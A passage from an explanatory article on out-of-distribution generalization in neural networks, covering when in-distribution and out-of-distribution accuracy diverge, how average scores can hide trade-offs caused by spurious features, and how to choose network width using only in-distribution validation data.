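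The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. ID accuracy was then almost the same for every model while OOD accuracy varied, so the points formed a vertical strip. They argue that many earlier studies missed the pattern because they discarded models with less than the best ID accuracy. In one benchmark, every method had been tuned to reach 98 to 99 percent ID accuracy, and its makers reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

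They found a trade-off of varying strength on four of five further datasets. On Waterbirds, ID and OOD accuracy often peaked at different stages of training. They attribute the trade-off to spurious features.

These experiments bear on width only indirectly, because the models differed in random seed, training time and training method, not in the number of hidden units. Teney and colleagues do dispute the advice of Wenzel and colleagues, from another large study, that reducing a model's capacity is a poor way to improve OOD performance. Their results show that this advice depends on a positive relation between in-distribution and OOD performance that may stop holding, but Teney and colleagues did not test smaller networks.

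### Where the dispute stands

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have largely moved from asking whether trade-offs exist to asking which shifts produce them and whether standard tests can detect them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, examined the OOD test sets that show a positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy. They found subsets, sometimes more than half of a test set, on which models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

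A single average can hide this. Suppose switching to a model with better ID accuracy lowers accuracy from 70 to 65 percent on 55 percent of the OOD images and raises it from 70 to 90 percent on the rest. Overall OOD accuracy then rises from 70 to about 76 percent. The method that found the subsets searched for examples on which the usual relation fails, so we can't infer from their size how often a new user would meet such a trade-off. But according to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers separated examples that are simply hard to classify from those affected by spurious correlations.

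*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets it examines show accuracy on the line, which suggests they are poor tests of that reliance. This weakens the argument that spurious features must be rare because benchmarks seldom show their effects. The result leaves open how many shifts in practice resemble the ones that expose this reliance.

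The relation between ID and OOD accuracy depends on the type of shift. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) finds that models with similar ID accuracy can perform very differently when the shift involves new classes. For image corruptions such as added noise or changed brightness, ID accuracy was the best predictor of OOD accuracy, though not always a reliable one. The relation can also change with the amount of training data, even within one dataset. In the tabular study, ID and OOD performance mostly improved together with small training sets but diverged on some of the same tasks with larger ones.

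Even a strong correlation across models does not establish the effect of widening one of them, because the models usually differ in architecture, training data or pretraining as well as size. A good pretrained model can beat a poor one on both distributions even if widening either model lowers its ID error and raises its OOD error.

A more accurate model can also have a higher loss. Suppose one model is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions and always gives its answer a probability of 80 percent. Its average log loss is 0.50. Another is right on 85 percent but always gives its answer a probability of 99 percent, and its loss is 0.70. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reports that, among saved versions of a model, the one with the best OOD accuracy had one of the worst OOD perplexities because it was so confident when wrong. Perplexity rises with log loss, so a width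 sweep could show accuracy on the line while OOD loss rises.

### Choosing a width with only ID validation data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method for handling new distributions is incomplete without a way to choose among models. According to *HAROOD* (2025), ID validation is still the usual way to choose in sensor-based human activity recognition. Choosing on the OOD test data would give a better model for that test, but the score would overstate how well the method works on unseen data.

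ID validation cannot show whether a gain from width will carry over to OOD data. ID loss kept falling as both the tabular networks and the hypernetworks widened. On most of the tables, a network of moderate width would have done about as well OOD as a much wider one, but a narrower hypernetwork would have done worse on every test. Choosing the narrowest network with nearly the best ID loss saves computation, but it does not reveal whether extra width would have helped OOD.

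Developers often have only ID validation data because they split their records at random. If the records have dates, they can train on the earlier ones and validate on the latest. If the records come from several hospitals or regions, they can hold out one at a time for validation. Rubachev and colleagues used validation data from a later period for most of their OOD selection. In an experiment with stronger shifts, increasing this validation set from 5,000 to 40,000 examples made little difference to the fully connected networks.

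But the split has to resemble the expected shift. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on new combinations of familiar attributes and compared ways of selecting them. Validating on a single combination left out of training usually led to worse models than ordinary ID validation. Even the models selected by ID validation were on average 9.26 percent less accurate than those selected using the test data.

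When developers have unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, they can estimate how much more often each kind of input occurs there and weight the validation errors accordingly. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes this method, importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007. With enough data, it estimates the OOD loss correctly under covariate shift, provided the validation set covers the new inputs, because weighting can't make up for inputs that are missing. If only one in a thousand threes is green, a validation set with 10,000 threes has about ten green ones, and the estimated loss for a distribution where threes are green depends on those ten.

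Unlabelled inputs also allow a simpler check on the choice of width. Developers can run a narrow and a wide classifier on them and count how often the predictions differ. Whenever two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 20 percent of the new inputs, at least one has an error rate of 10 percent or more on those inputs. The count does not identify the better width, and two networks that agree may both be wrong. But if the two networks agree on nearly all ID inputs and disagree on many of the new ones, the choice of width matters after the shift, and ID validation cannot show which width is better.
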